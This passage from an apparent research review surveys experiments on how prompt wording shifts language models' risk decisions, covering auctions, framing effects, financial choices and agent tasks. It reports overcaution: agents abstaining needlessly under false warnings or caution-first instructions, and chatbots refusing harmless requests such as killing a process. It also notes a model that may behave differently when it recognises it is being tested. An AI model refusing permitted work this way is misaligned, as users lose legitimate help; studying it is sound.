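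None of the gain, loss or endowment wordings had a reliable effect on bids, but the risk-averse instruction did, and it increased errors in all four models. This is the most direct evidence that wording can produce misapplied risk reasoning, since a risk-averse bidder should bid the same as anyone else. The average bid was $4.71 below value, which implies that hardly any bids were above it. Taking 20% off every value, as in the coin-toss example, would make bids $4.90 too low on average, so the models may have copied that discount, though the averages are not enough to confirm this.

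An explicit instruction to be risk-averse is a much stronger prompt than a mention of losses. The instruction described an attitude to gambles, and applying it to a second-price bid requires the mistaken belief that bidding less is safer. A model might, however, reasonably take the instruction as a request for low bids, in which case its error would be misunderstanding what the user wants.

The researchers had singled out four comparisons, including those for the two helpful statements at the bottom of the table. Both helpful effects were significant when tested on their own but narrowly missed significance after correction for 20 tests. A stricter check based on differences between models did not confirm these effects or the two harmful ones, but such a check has little power with only four models.

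In the school task, most gain and loss wordings made rankings worse, but the results were noisy. Errors rose from 4.2% to about 12.6% when the prompt contrasted the price someone would sell at with the price they would buy at, and to 18.8% when it gave the model a risk-averse attitude.

Two wordings about rejection had opposite effects. When the prompt asked the model where it would apply if its first choice rejected it, and whether this affected its ranking, errors rose to 7.8%, mostly because of GPT-4o and Gemma. When the prompt instead explained that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", errors fell to 0.2%. The first prompt also simplified the description of the procedure, so the question about rejection was not its only difference from the standard version. Still, the contrast suggests that treating rejection as a risk caused some of the errors, and that explaining why rejection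 does no harm can remove them. Bad arithmetic cannot explain the errors, because the task only requires copying a ranking.

### What the models wrote before bidding

The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and some plans contain misapplied risk reasoning. For an item worth $44, Gemini bid $43.90 "to avoid overbidding and risking a loss". Bidding $44 could not have caused a loss, because the winner never pays more than their own bid. Under the standard rules, phrases about overpaying appeared in 23% of Gemini's plans and 89% of Gemma's.

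However, the most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. That would make sense in a first-price auction and need not involve any thought about risk. The two motives are hard to tell apart in writing. Zhu and colleagues had another language model label a sample of the plans. It agreed with only 6% of the labels their phrase search gave to plans about avoiding overpayment, and usually put these plans in a different category.

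Most errors under the standard wording therefore seem to have occurred because the models failed to apply the stated payment rule. Misapplied risk reasoning also seems to have contributed, especially for Gemma. Arithmetic mistakes contributed little, since when a plan named an amount, the bid matched it almost exactly.

How often the models' plans mentioned risk was also a poor guide to the size of their bidding errors. A prompt to consider the worst case for every bid raised the share of plans with worst-case language from 2% to 43% but barely changed the bids. Telling models that a bid decides who wins but not the price improved bids considerably, though none of the 600 plans written afterward repeated the point.

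Switching to an ascending auction also moved average bids closer to the true value for all four models, with Gemma's shortfall dropping from $5.30 to $0.30. In this format, the price rises step by step and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. A bidder who leaves when the price reaches her value gets the same result as with a truthful sealed bid, but at each step she can see that it is safe to stay in while the price is below her value.

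More capable models make far fewer of these mistakes. Under the standard wording, the average error across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was $0.03, and many of their plans contained a formal argument for truthful bidding. But accurate rewording still misled some of them. When the rules described the highest rival bid as the "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

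In 145 of its plans, Claude worked out the standard strategy for a first-price auction, which is to bid two-thirds of one's value when there are three bidders. Its reasoning was sound for that kind of auction, but it was bidding in a different kind. Fear of loss had little to do with the mistake, which closely resembles recognition failure in people, because Claude treated a decision in which attitudes to risk are irrelevant as one in which they matter.

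### Money now or money later

Choices between money now and money later are closer to risk-free, because each option has one stated outcome. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The right answer normally depends on how patient the user is, so in one version the researchers added that the user wanted choices consistent with a stated annual interest rate, continuously compounded.

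At an annual rate r, $100 grows to 100 × e^(rT) dollars in T years, or $105.13 after one year at 5%. The model should therefore take $106 in a year over $100 now, but turn down $105. The prompt did not guarantee the later payment, so a model could treat it as uncertain. But nothing in the prompt suggested that the payment might not arrive, and discounting further for risk would go against the instruction to use the stated rate.

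The researchers tested rates from 1% to 20% and chose amounts just above and just below the point where the two options are equal. A model that always took the $100 for safety would have been right only about half the time. The 15 models tested were right 94% to 100% of the time, so they clearly followed the stated rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest, and six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 100% after rounding. Poor arithmetic is the most natural explanation for the few errors, because a small slip is enough to reverse a choice so close to the cutoff. At 10%, for example, $100 becomes $110.52 in a year with continuous compounding but only $110 with simple annual interest. However, the accuracy figures alone cannot rule out an occasional preference for immediate money.

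When no rate was stated, the models' choices implied annual rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over one month, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied rate was 24.8%. In one of 20 trials, it chose $100 immediately over $105 a month later, turning down a return equivalent to more than 58% a year. It gave as reasons that the immediate payment was free of risk, while with the later one the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, or an administrative error might occur.

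The prompt neither mentioned nor excluded these dangers, and it let the model decide how much a delay should matter. The model's explanation therefore relies on an inferred risk, which is rather far-fetched given the size of the return, but it is not a clear case of misapplied risk reasoning. When the prompt stated an interest rate, the same model's accuracy rounded to 100%. The model may still have mentioned default in its explanations, but the risk of default almost never changed its choice.

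## Wording that changes choices while the odds stay the same

Nearly all the choices in the following experiments involve real risk. A disease programme may fail or a stock may lose money, so a cautious choice and a bold one can both be defensible. If new wording alone shifts a model's choice, it has changed how the model treats that risk. This does not show that the model would see risk in a guaranteed payment. The one exception is a small experiment with guaranteed payments, which is discussed with the evidence on financial advice.

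### Gain and loss wording

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, modeled four scenarios on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. An outbreak threatens 600 people, a crisis a $600,000 reserve fund, a storm 600 units of city equipment, and a wildfire 600 hectares of forest. The safe option keeps a third for certain, and the risky one keeps either everything or nothing. The chance of keeping everything is 1 in 3 for the outbreak and the storm, and somewhere between 10% and 50% for the crisis and the wildfire.

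Every scenario had a gain version ("200 people are saved for certain") and a loss version ("400 people will die for certain"). The six models answered without reasoning first and made 11,519 choices in all. The wording gap is how many percentage points more often a model chose the safe option in the gain version than in the loss version. The table shows this gap for models that saw only the scenario and for models that could first read two, three or four cards with more information.

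| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
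| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models gambled more under loss wording, as prospect theory predicts, with gaps of 27 to 79 points. Mentioning losses therefore doesn't always make a model more careful. In these scenarios, loss wording presents the safe option as a certain loss, so the gamble is the only chance of avoiding a loss.

The cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. A model picked cards by their titles, read them, and then chose. The gap was smaller than without cards in 17 of 18 comparisons, but it was reliably below the researchers' threshold of 10 points in only two. GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none.

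The gaps may have narrowed for reasons other than the extra information itself. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, such as a two-week delay or unknown side effects, and when models could open three or four cards, they opened the worst-case card at least 90% of the time. A model that leaned towards gambling under loss wording therefore received new reasons to choose the safe option. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a model that read several had seen both wordings. Finally, the card prompts took two turns of conversation instead of one, although this cannot explain the changes from two cards to four, when the gap narrowed in four models and widened in two.

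For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from one text, the outbreak described in terms of deaths. They chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs with that text, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. Their answers may reflect training on this textbook problem or the effect of mentioning death. The two outbreak versions also aren't exactly equivalent, because the gain version is incomplete in the way DeKay studied in people.

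When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the original scenarios without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording, the no-card gap also varied, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. They tested 198 students as well, whose gap was 19 points when they had opened no more than one card. But the students saw the gain scenarios before the loss scenarios, and the two sets covered different topics, so their gap is a poor basis for judging the models.

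### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on three pairs of bets. One pair offered a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The researchers varied the order of the options, turned the wins into losses, and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical argument. They also presented some bets as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the odds.

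The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices that closely tracked expected value, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. Their choices changed with the order of the options, whether the options involved wins or losses, and the kind of explanation requested. Lists of past payoffs moved their choices further from expected value, but a list is only a sample, so it does not give exactly the same information as the odds.

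To find out why, Ge and colleagues compared downloadable models from the same families. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a reasoning model, and the ordinary chat version did not. They found the same split in Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor. This is plausible, but such training also teaches a model to write out its working, so the comparison cannot show whether the skill or the written working made the difference. Later training can apparently undo the benefit, since the chat version of Olmo started from an early stage of the reasoning version and still ended up in the conversational group.

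Most models came closer to expected value when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them further away again. Asking for mathematics did not make a conversational model behave like a reasoning one. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could answer first and justify the answer afterwards, when a calculation could no longer change it.

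The two studies' results appear consistent, but their gain and loss frames differ in kind. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, having switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, and the two models that appear in both studies were sensitive to framing in both. However, Chandramouli and Gernand described one outcome in two ways, while Ge and colleagues changed the outcome itself, so that an 80% chance of winning 5,000 became an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Someone who follows expected value should respond to that change, because an average win of 4,000 is better than a certain win of 3,500, but an average loss of 4,000 is worse than a certain loss of 3,500.

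Their measure of consistency rewards this reversal. Let p_gain be the share of runs in which a model picks the gamble when the payoffs are wins, and p_loss the share when they are losses. The score is

1 − |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|

averaged over all the bets. A model that follows expected value has p_gain = 1 and p_loss = 0 in the example, and scores a perfect 1. The typical person in prospect theory takes the sure win and gambles on the loss, so that p_gain = 0 and p_loss = 1, and this person also scores 1. Someone who picks the certain option both times scores 0. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores framing in the usual sense. The better evidence for the reasoning models is how closely their choices tracked expected value.

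In that study, one option always had an expected value at least slightly higher than the other's. In Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak and storm scenarios, both options keep 200 on average, so even a model that calculates perfectly has to choose on some other basis. Reasoning models may resist the influence of wording only when a calculation gives them the answer.

Results from high-stakes advice fit this idea. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, 2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which someone asks whether to take a particular action. Each scenario had two versions with the same odds. For example, one gave a 60% chance of a favourable outcome, and the other a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain, and their answers changed between versions in 32.4% of matched cases. The rate was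 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, but still 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models Ge and colleagues found to be insensitive.

Only 0.63% of cases flipped between yes and no. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and in 92% of them the loss wording produced the more cautious answer, either "no" instead of "uncertain" or "uncertain" instead of "yes". Loss wording had the opposite effect in the outbreak and wildfire scenarios. This is probably because the loss wording here described the possible failure of the one action under discussion, and the user could avoid that failure by doing nothing. Whether loss wording makes a model more cautious seems to depend on which option it describes.

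### The same odds in sport, careers and war

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) varied the scenario but kept the payoffs the same. Each scenario offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points, so all three options were worth half a point on average. The points stood for market share, career progress, a lead in a championship game, or control of territory or trade routes. Five models made each choice 25 times. Two, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode, reasoned before answering.

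| Scenario | Chose the sure option, gain version | Chose the sure option, loss version | Chose the 25% gamble, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | 0% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | 0% |
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 86% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | 1% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | 0% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | 0% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | 6% |

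The subject of the scenario clearly affected choices. In the gain versions alone, the share of sure choices ranged from 40% to 89%, although the payoffs were identical. The championship game produced by far the largest framing effect, and the career scenario produced a strong effect in the opposite direction. Payne writes in the abstract that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones, which is true of the maritime and border crises compared with the merger, but not compared with the championship game.

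This is less clearly bias, because the stories differed in facts that a sensible adviser would consider. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied, but in the loss version, the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left. Holding the opponent back by half a point is useless to that team, and GPT-4o gave this as its reason for attacking. In the loss version of the career scenario, layoffs are spreading through the industry, which is a good reason to accept a guaranteed job.

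The military scenarios also involve risk in the sense of possible harm. When o3 rejected the largest operation, it cited probable casualties and a wider conflict among its reasons. The payoffs include neither, but both are reasonable to infer from an attack on another state's forces. Across the three English-language scenarios about relations between states, the models chose to escalate only once. Payne's results are therefore good evidence that two decisions with the same stated odds can still differ, but weaker evidence that wording alone distorted the models' judgement.

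Reasoning did little to reduce the effect of wording. Payne scored the three options 0, 1 and 2 for risk, and in the championship game o3's average score was 1.64 higher in the loss version than in the gain version. The difference was 1.84 for GPT-4o, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it was 1.68 with thinking and 1.80 without. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time. These values were equal, so they gave no reason to choose one option over another, but o3 still took more risk in the loss versions of the maritime and border crises.

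Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation, starting either at a reference point or below it. Asked for the action with the highest expected value, o3 gave indifference as its answer in all 200 runs, and GPT-4o did in 196. Payne concludes that the framing effect is embedded in language. However, Payne also defined the value of each outcome as equal to its size and told the models to maximise the average, neither of which was in the stories. Either removing the stories or adding these instructions could have made the framing effect disappear.

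In the last variation, the models had to name a single action. They picked the sure option in all 399 valid answers, whatever the starting point. In one run, o3 wrote that "a natural tie-breaker is to select the risk-free option". The three actions were equally good by the stated goal, so this choice was not a mistake. But it comes close to misapplied risk reasoning, because o3 based its choice on the spread of outcomes, which the prompt had made irrelevant. The sure option was also first on the list, so the models might have picked it for its position rather than its lack of risk.

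### Telling a model which experiment it is in

Training text includes descriptions of framing experiments, so a framing effect in a model might be an imitation of published results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this on gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's downloadable reasoning model. Some prompts named the psychological experiment, and others presented the same choice as a routine task. Bose used both the textbook disease problem and an invented scenario about a logistics failure, with about 160 answers in each condition.

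Without the name, the model nearly always took the sure option, and the share of sure choices was only 0.02 higher under gain wording than under loss wording in both scenarios. With the name, the difference rose to 0.62 in the disease problem and 0.79 in the invented one. Bose puts the effect in people at about 0.50.

Bose rejects the explanation that the model merely recalled the famous percentages, because the effect should then have been larger in the disease problem, where those percentages apply. Two other explanations remain open. The model may have learned a general pattern, that subjects in framing experiments gamble to avoid losses, and may follow it in any scenario that carries the label. Or it may behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. Bose also notes that the name of an experiment can be a hint about the expected answer, whether or not the model connects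 the name with any research.

Some of Bose's other experiments help to choose between these. Naming the sunk-cost experiment, which tests whether people persist with a failing project because they have already spent money on it, had practically no effect, so the model does not produce every bias that a prompt mentions. However, that prompt described abandoning the project as more cost-effective, whereas the disease problem has no right answer that could counteract a label. Yet in a conformity experiment with an obvious right answer, the label raised agreement with a unanimous but mistaken group from 0% to 83%, and some replies gave the correct answer before the group's. This looks more like playing a part than a failure of judgement.

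A script is perhaps the simplest explanation of the framing results, but Bose has not tried giving the model the wrong label, which would be the most helpful test. If a framing problem labelled as an anchoring study still produced a large framing effect, the particular script could not be the reason. The evidence also comes from one model and one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may have more to do with those two scenarios than with novelty. Labels do not always change responses either, as the conformity label had no effect on two Llama models when nothing else in the prompt encouraged agreement.

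Chandramouli and Gernand's results are harder to explain, because they found large gaps even though their prompts never mentioned framing. The prompts told each model that it was "a participant in a decision-making study", which may have had the same effect as naming framing. But they also used different models, none of which reasoned before answering. Running one model with and without that sentence would show how much it contributes.

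### Irrelevant pictures and financial advice

A prompt's wording could change what a model believes about the odds or what it does with that belief. To separate the two, Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models invest in either a stock or a bond over six rounds. The bond always paid $3. The stock was either good or bad for all six rounds. In each round, a good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10 and a bad one had a 25% chance; otherwise, the payoff was −$10. The models did not know which kind of stock they had, but they saw its payoff after every round.

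If p is the probability that the stock is good, the chance of receiving $10 is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.25 + 0.5p. The stock's expected value is then

10 × (0.25 + 0.5p) − 10 × (0.75 − 0.5p) = 10p − 5

The stock's expected value exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. At the start, p is 0.5. One payment of $10 raises p to 0.75 and the stock's expected value to $2.50, so a risk-neutral investor still buys the bond. A second $10 payment raises p to 0.9 and the expected value to $4.

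Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described what memories it brought to mind. The pictures ranged from crime scenes to marriage proposals. Although the instructions said that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment, more positive ones made the model more likely to choose the stock. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups from most negative to most positive, and each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The models' estimates of p hardly moved, averaging 49% when the correct average was 50%.

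The paper's title suggests that the models knew the right answer and then acted against it, which fairly describes many individual choices. They bought the stock 46% of the time, much more often than their own estimates justified. A large gap remained when Zheng removed the pictures, so the pictures did not create it. An investor who enjoys risk might also buy at a p below 0.8 without being confused, but a stable taste for risk cannot explain why the same estimate led to different choices after different pictures. In either case the models erred by taking too much risk, so this is not an example of excessive caution.

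The order of the questions may also make the estimates look more robust than they are. In the main experiment, the model chose soon after seeing the picture but gave its estimate later, after it had been shown the stock's latest payoff. When Zheng asked for the estimate straight after the picture, the pictures also had a small but statistically significant effect on the estimate. Irrelevant material may therefore have the most influence on the answer that immediately follows it.

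Much of the effect probably came from the text of the memory the model had just written, which stayed in the conversation. Among replies to the same picture, a more cheerful memory made the model more likely to buy the stock. The pictures had less influence on GPT-5 models, and also less when a model had reported high confidence in its estimate. Telling the models to base the choice only on their stated probability did not close the gap between their estimates and choices.

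An appendix to the paper reports the experiment with sure payments, so the earlier statement that a search had found no tests of deterministic mirrors on models needs correcting. Zheng gave Oprea's boxes to GPT-4o, to GPT-4o with an instruction to reason step by step, and to o1, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o valued the lotteries and the mirrors similarly and showed the fourfold pattern with both. For example, it tended to undervalue likely gains even when the rule guaranteed their average. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the errors, and o1's valuations were close to the correct amounts throughout.

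This is direct evidence that a model can misjudge a risk-free payment in the way people misjudge gambles, but it does not show that GPT-4o saw a risk. Zheng, like Oprea, attributes the misjudgment to the difficulty of the task. The improvement with reasoning fits that explanation, but it fits recognition failure equally well, because a model that works through the payment rule is more likely to notice that nothing is left to chance. Zheng also used a price list, so the objection about careless answers in Oprea's experiment applies here too. Telling these explanations apart would require asking the model what each set of boxes pays.

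### Assumptions that come with a familiar game

Sometimes a model chooses without using the stated payoffs. Ong (2026) studied this in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years. A well-known strategy, tit for tat, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's last move.

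Ong then swapped the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the rules and changed nothing else. A model that bases its choice on the rules should swap its answers too, so one that always cooperates in the standard game should always defect in the flipped one. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo played the first round 20 times under each of three wordings. The first wording named the game. The second left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third called the moves X and Y and replaced years in prison with lost dollars. The table shows how often the models chose "defect", or Y, in the standard and flipped games.

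| Wording | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, direct answer | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| Name removed | 0%, then 35% | 0%, then 70% | 10%, then 15% | 0%, then 0% |
| Neutral wording | 5%, then 100% | 25%, then 70% | 11%, then 75% | 0%, then 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model responded to the flipped rules. Both recommended tit for tat and began by cooperating, although "cooperate" now had the consequences of defecting. Both mostly adapted when the wording was neutral. The change from prison terms to dollars may have contributed, but the results for GPT-4o suggest that the vocabulary accounted for most of the shift, since removing the name alone had an effect.

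Reasoning step by step helped GPT-4o follow the rules under the neutral wording. When the familiar verbs remained, GPT-4o adapted in only 7 of 20 runs with reasoning, compared with 14 without it, though the difference is uncertain with so few runs. In some of its reasoning, it identified the game from the description and then recalled one of the original payoffs instead of the one in the prompt, so it worked out the wrong problem. Ong did not test any models trained to reason.

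In a single round of the flipped game, "cooperate" brings a shorter prison sentence whatever the other player does. The sentence is zero years instead of one if the other player defects, and three instead of five if the other player cooperates. So the models did not necessarily do worse by giving the same answers after the rules changed. Those unchanged answers, together with the reasons the models wrote down, are the evidence that they ignored the rules.

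Ong's models and Zheng's therefore failed in different ways. Asking GPT-4o to state the payoffs of the flipped game would often have exposed its error, whereas Zheng's models gave nearly correct probabilities and a picture still affected their choices. In the second-price auction, the phrase "price to win" led Claude Sonnet 5 to use the strategy for another kind of auction, which is the same type of mistake as the errors in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither the auction mistake nor the prisoner's dilemma errors came from a dislike of risk. But a guaranteed payment written as 0.8 × $30 resembles a lottery at least as closely as Ong's flipped game resembles the original, and a model that relies on that resemblance would apply the caution that suits a lottery.

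## Warning words, cautious instructions and harmless requests

Wording can also make a model see risk in the sense of possible harm, rather than uncertain payoffs. Researchers have tested explicit warnings, general instructions to be careful, and alarming words in harmless requests. Their experiments do not involve choices between guaranteed payments, so they can only suggest how a model might treat such a choice. The hazard is real in some tasks, contradicted by official records in others, and absent from most of the harmless requests.

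### A warning or the same facts without one

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a warning with a plain statement. The experiment tested three agents, which are models that use software tools to do tasks such as reading files and sending reports. Their office tasks involved a document under a litigation hold, a restriction on material that a court case may need. In the explicit version, a notice partly in capitals called the document confidential, announced a mandatory hold, and prohibited anyone from copying, summarising or distributing it. The factual version stated that the document was an exhibit in an active case, that a subpoena listed it, and that the legal department had added it to the held files.

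Both versions described the same hold. In the experiment, that hold counted as real and as enough reason not to go ahead, so abstaining was the correct response to either wording.

| Model | Abstained, explicit warning | Abstained, factual description | Gap | Gap in publishing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% | 47 points | 43 points |
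| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% | 29 points | −14 points |

These percentages come from only seven tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro abstained in all seven with the warning and in none with the factual description. If wording made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all seven going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^7, or about 1.6%. For the other two models, too few tasks changed to rule out chance, even though Xiao ran GPT-5.4 three times on each task.

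The effect also did not replicate consistently. In seven further tasks, which involved writing and publishing documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap disappeared and Gemini 3 Flash's reversed by a margin of one task. The contrast between 100% and 0% comes from one model in one setting.

Even there, the warning did not cause needless caution. The agents made their mistakes under the factual description, when they went ahead despite the hold. The experiment suggests that warning words can influence a decision more than the facts behind them, but in these tasks the words pushed the agents towards the right answer.

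The two versions differed in explicitness as well as tone. The notice stated what nobody was allowed to do, whereas the factual description left the agent to work that out. A litigation hold mainly stops people from destroying or altering evidence and does not normally stop them from reading or summarising it, so an agent could have understood every fact in the record and still seen no reason to stop. Xiao acknowledges that the comparison mixes warning vocabulary with the explicitness of the restriction. Testing a calm sentence stating that the legal department had forbidden distribution would help to separate the two.

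Warning words do not always work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark from which Xiao took the tasks, describes a run in which GPT-5.4 mentioned that a document was labelled confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway.

### An instruction to put caution first

Xiao's larger experiment tested a general instruction to be careful. Each of its 51 tasks had two versions, one without a warning and one with a false warning that work on the item had to stop. The official records showed no such restriction, so the agent should have completed the task, after checking the records if necessary. Xiao counted a needless abstention when an agent succeeded without the warning but failed with it.

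The agents did the tasks once with their ordinary instructions and once with an added instruction to put caution first.

| Model | Needless abstention, ordinary instructions | Needless abstention, caution first | Success without a warning, ordinary instructions | Success without a warning, caution first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |
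| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |

The instruction raised Gemini 3 Flash's needless abstentions from 5 to 44. The model still completed 96% of the tasks that contained no warning, so the instruction had changed how it responded to warnings, not how well it did the work in general. In 16 publishing tasks, the instruction also raised needless abstention from 25% to 75% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 12% to 50% for Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 44%.

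However, the instruction required the agent to look for any sign of risk, including warnings and holds, and to stop and report to the user if it found one. An agent that stopped at a false warning was following that instruction, so the result is better evidence of what a blanket rule does than of a model misjudging danger. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that the file's record listed it as approved and unrestricted but still followed the rule, writing, "I treated the visible banner as authoritative."

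On tasks with no sign of danger, the cautious instruction lowered GPT-5.4's success rate without a warning from 88% to 71%. Some of those failures may be excessive caution and others may be ordinary mistakes, but the score does not separate them. The drop also makes GPT-5.4's needless abstention look smaller than it was, because the count of needless abstentions excludes tasks that the agent also fails without a warning. With a false warning present, GPT-5.4 completed 17 fewer tasks under the cautious instruction, but the count rose by only seven.

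### More careful or just more reluctant?

A cautious instruction might help a chatbot tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it might make the chatbot refuse more of both. Refusal rates for unsafe requests rise in either case, so they can't distinguish the two effects. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated them with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise.

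Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and its reluctance to refuse is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

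A model with a higher d′ separates safe from unsafe requests better, and one with a lower c refuses more readily, whether or not the request is dangerous.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models 72 different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Some prompts favoured refusal, with wording that ranged from "Be safety-first when responding" to detailed rules. Others favoured answering directly whenever the model could. The average c was 0.30 with the prompts that favoured refusal and 0.55 with those that favoured answering, and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusal prompts. Differences in d′ between types of prompt were smaller and less consistent.

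For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average in the study, the change in c from the cautious wording would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%. It would also raise refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Across all prompt types, replacing vague wording with explicit conditions and a fallback for uncertain cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but barely changed d′. The results for the newest models deserve less weight because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 different requests, compared with 850 for the downloadable models. Another reason for caution is that a language model classified the responses, and it agreed with a human rater on only 69% of a small sample from those three models.

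Other experiments found a similar trade-off. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety-focused system prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and of safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. With these figures in the formulas, d′ rises slightly, from 1.34 to 1.50, and c falls sharply, from 0.44 to −0.04, so the prompt mainly made the model more willing to refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that adding a safety instruction raised refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% for gpt-oss-20b.

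### Alarming words in harmless requests

Programmers often need to "kill" a process, which means stopping a running program. A model that refuses to explain how because the request mentions killing is over-refusing, or treating a harmless request as harmful. Even without more information about the user, it is clear that nobody will get hurt.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of this behaviour. It contained 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. For example, it paired killing a Python process with killing a person. Other safe requests used words with two meanings, such as "coke", or were about historical events, violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters.

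Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe requests with its original system prompt. It partially refused another 21.6%, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport before suggesting ways to pass the time. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. When the researchers added a safety prompt to a model from the French company Mistral, full refusals rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. A cautious instruction can therefore add to the effect of an alarming word.

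Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words. A later paper, *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), supports this explanation. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered refusals of harmless requests by 3 to 28 percentage points in eight downloadable models.

But a sensitive word can lead a model to refuse either because it misinterprets the request or because it applies a rule despite interpreting the request correctly. Asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 treated the question as one about illegal drugs. Asked how to kill someone in *Call of Duty*, it identified the killing as fictional but still refused to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". People show a similar division with guaranteed payments. Some mistake the payment for a gamble, while others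 describe it correctly but still choose the smaller sum.

### How often current models over-refuse

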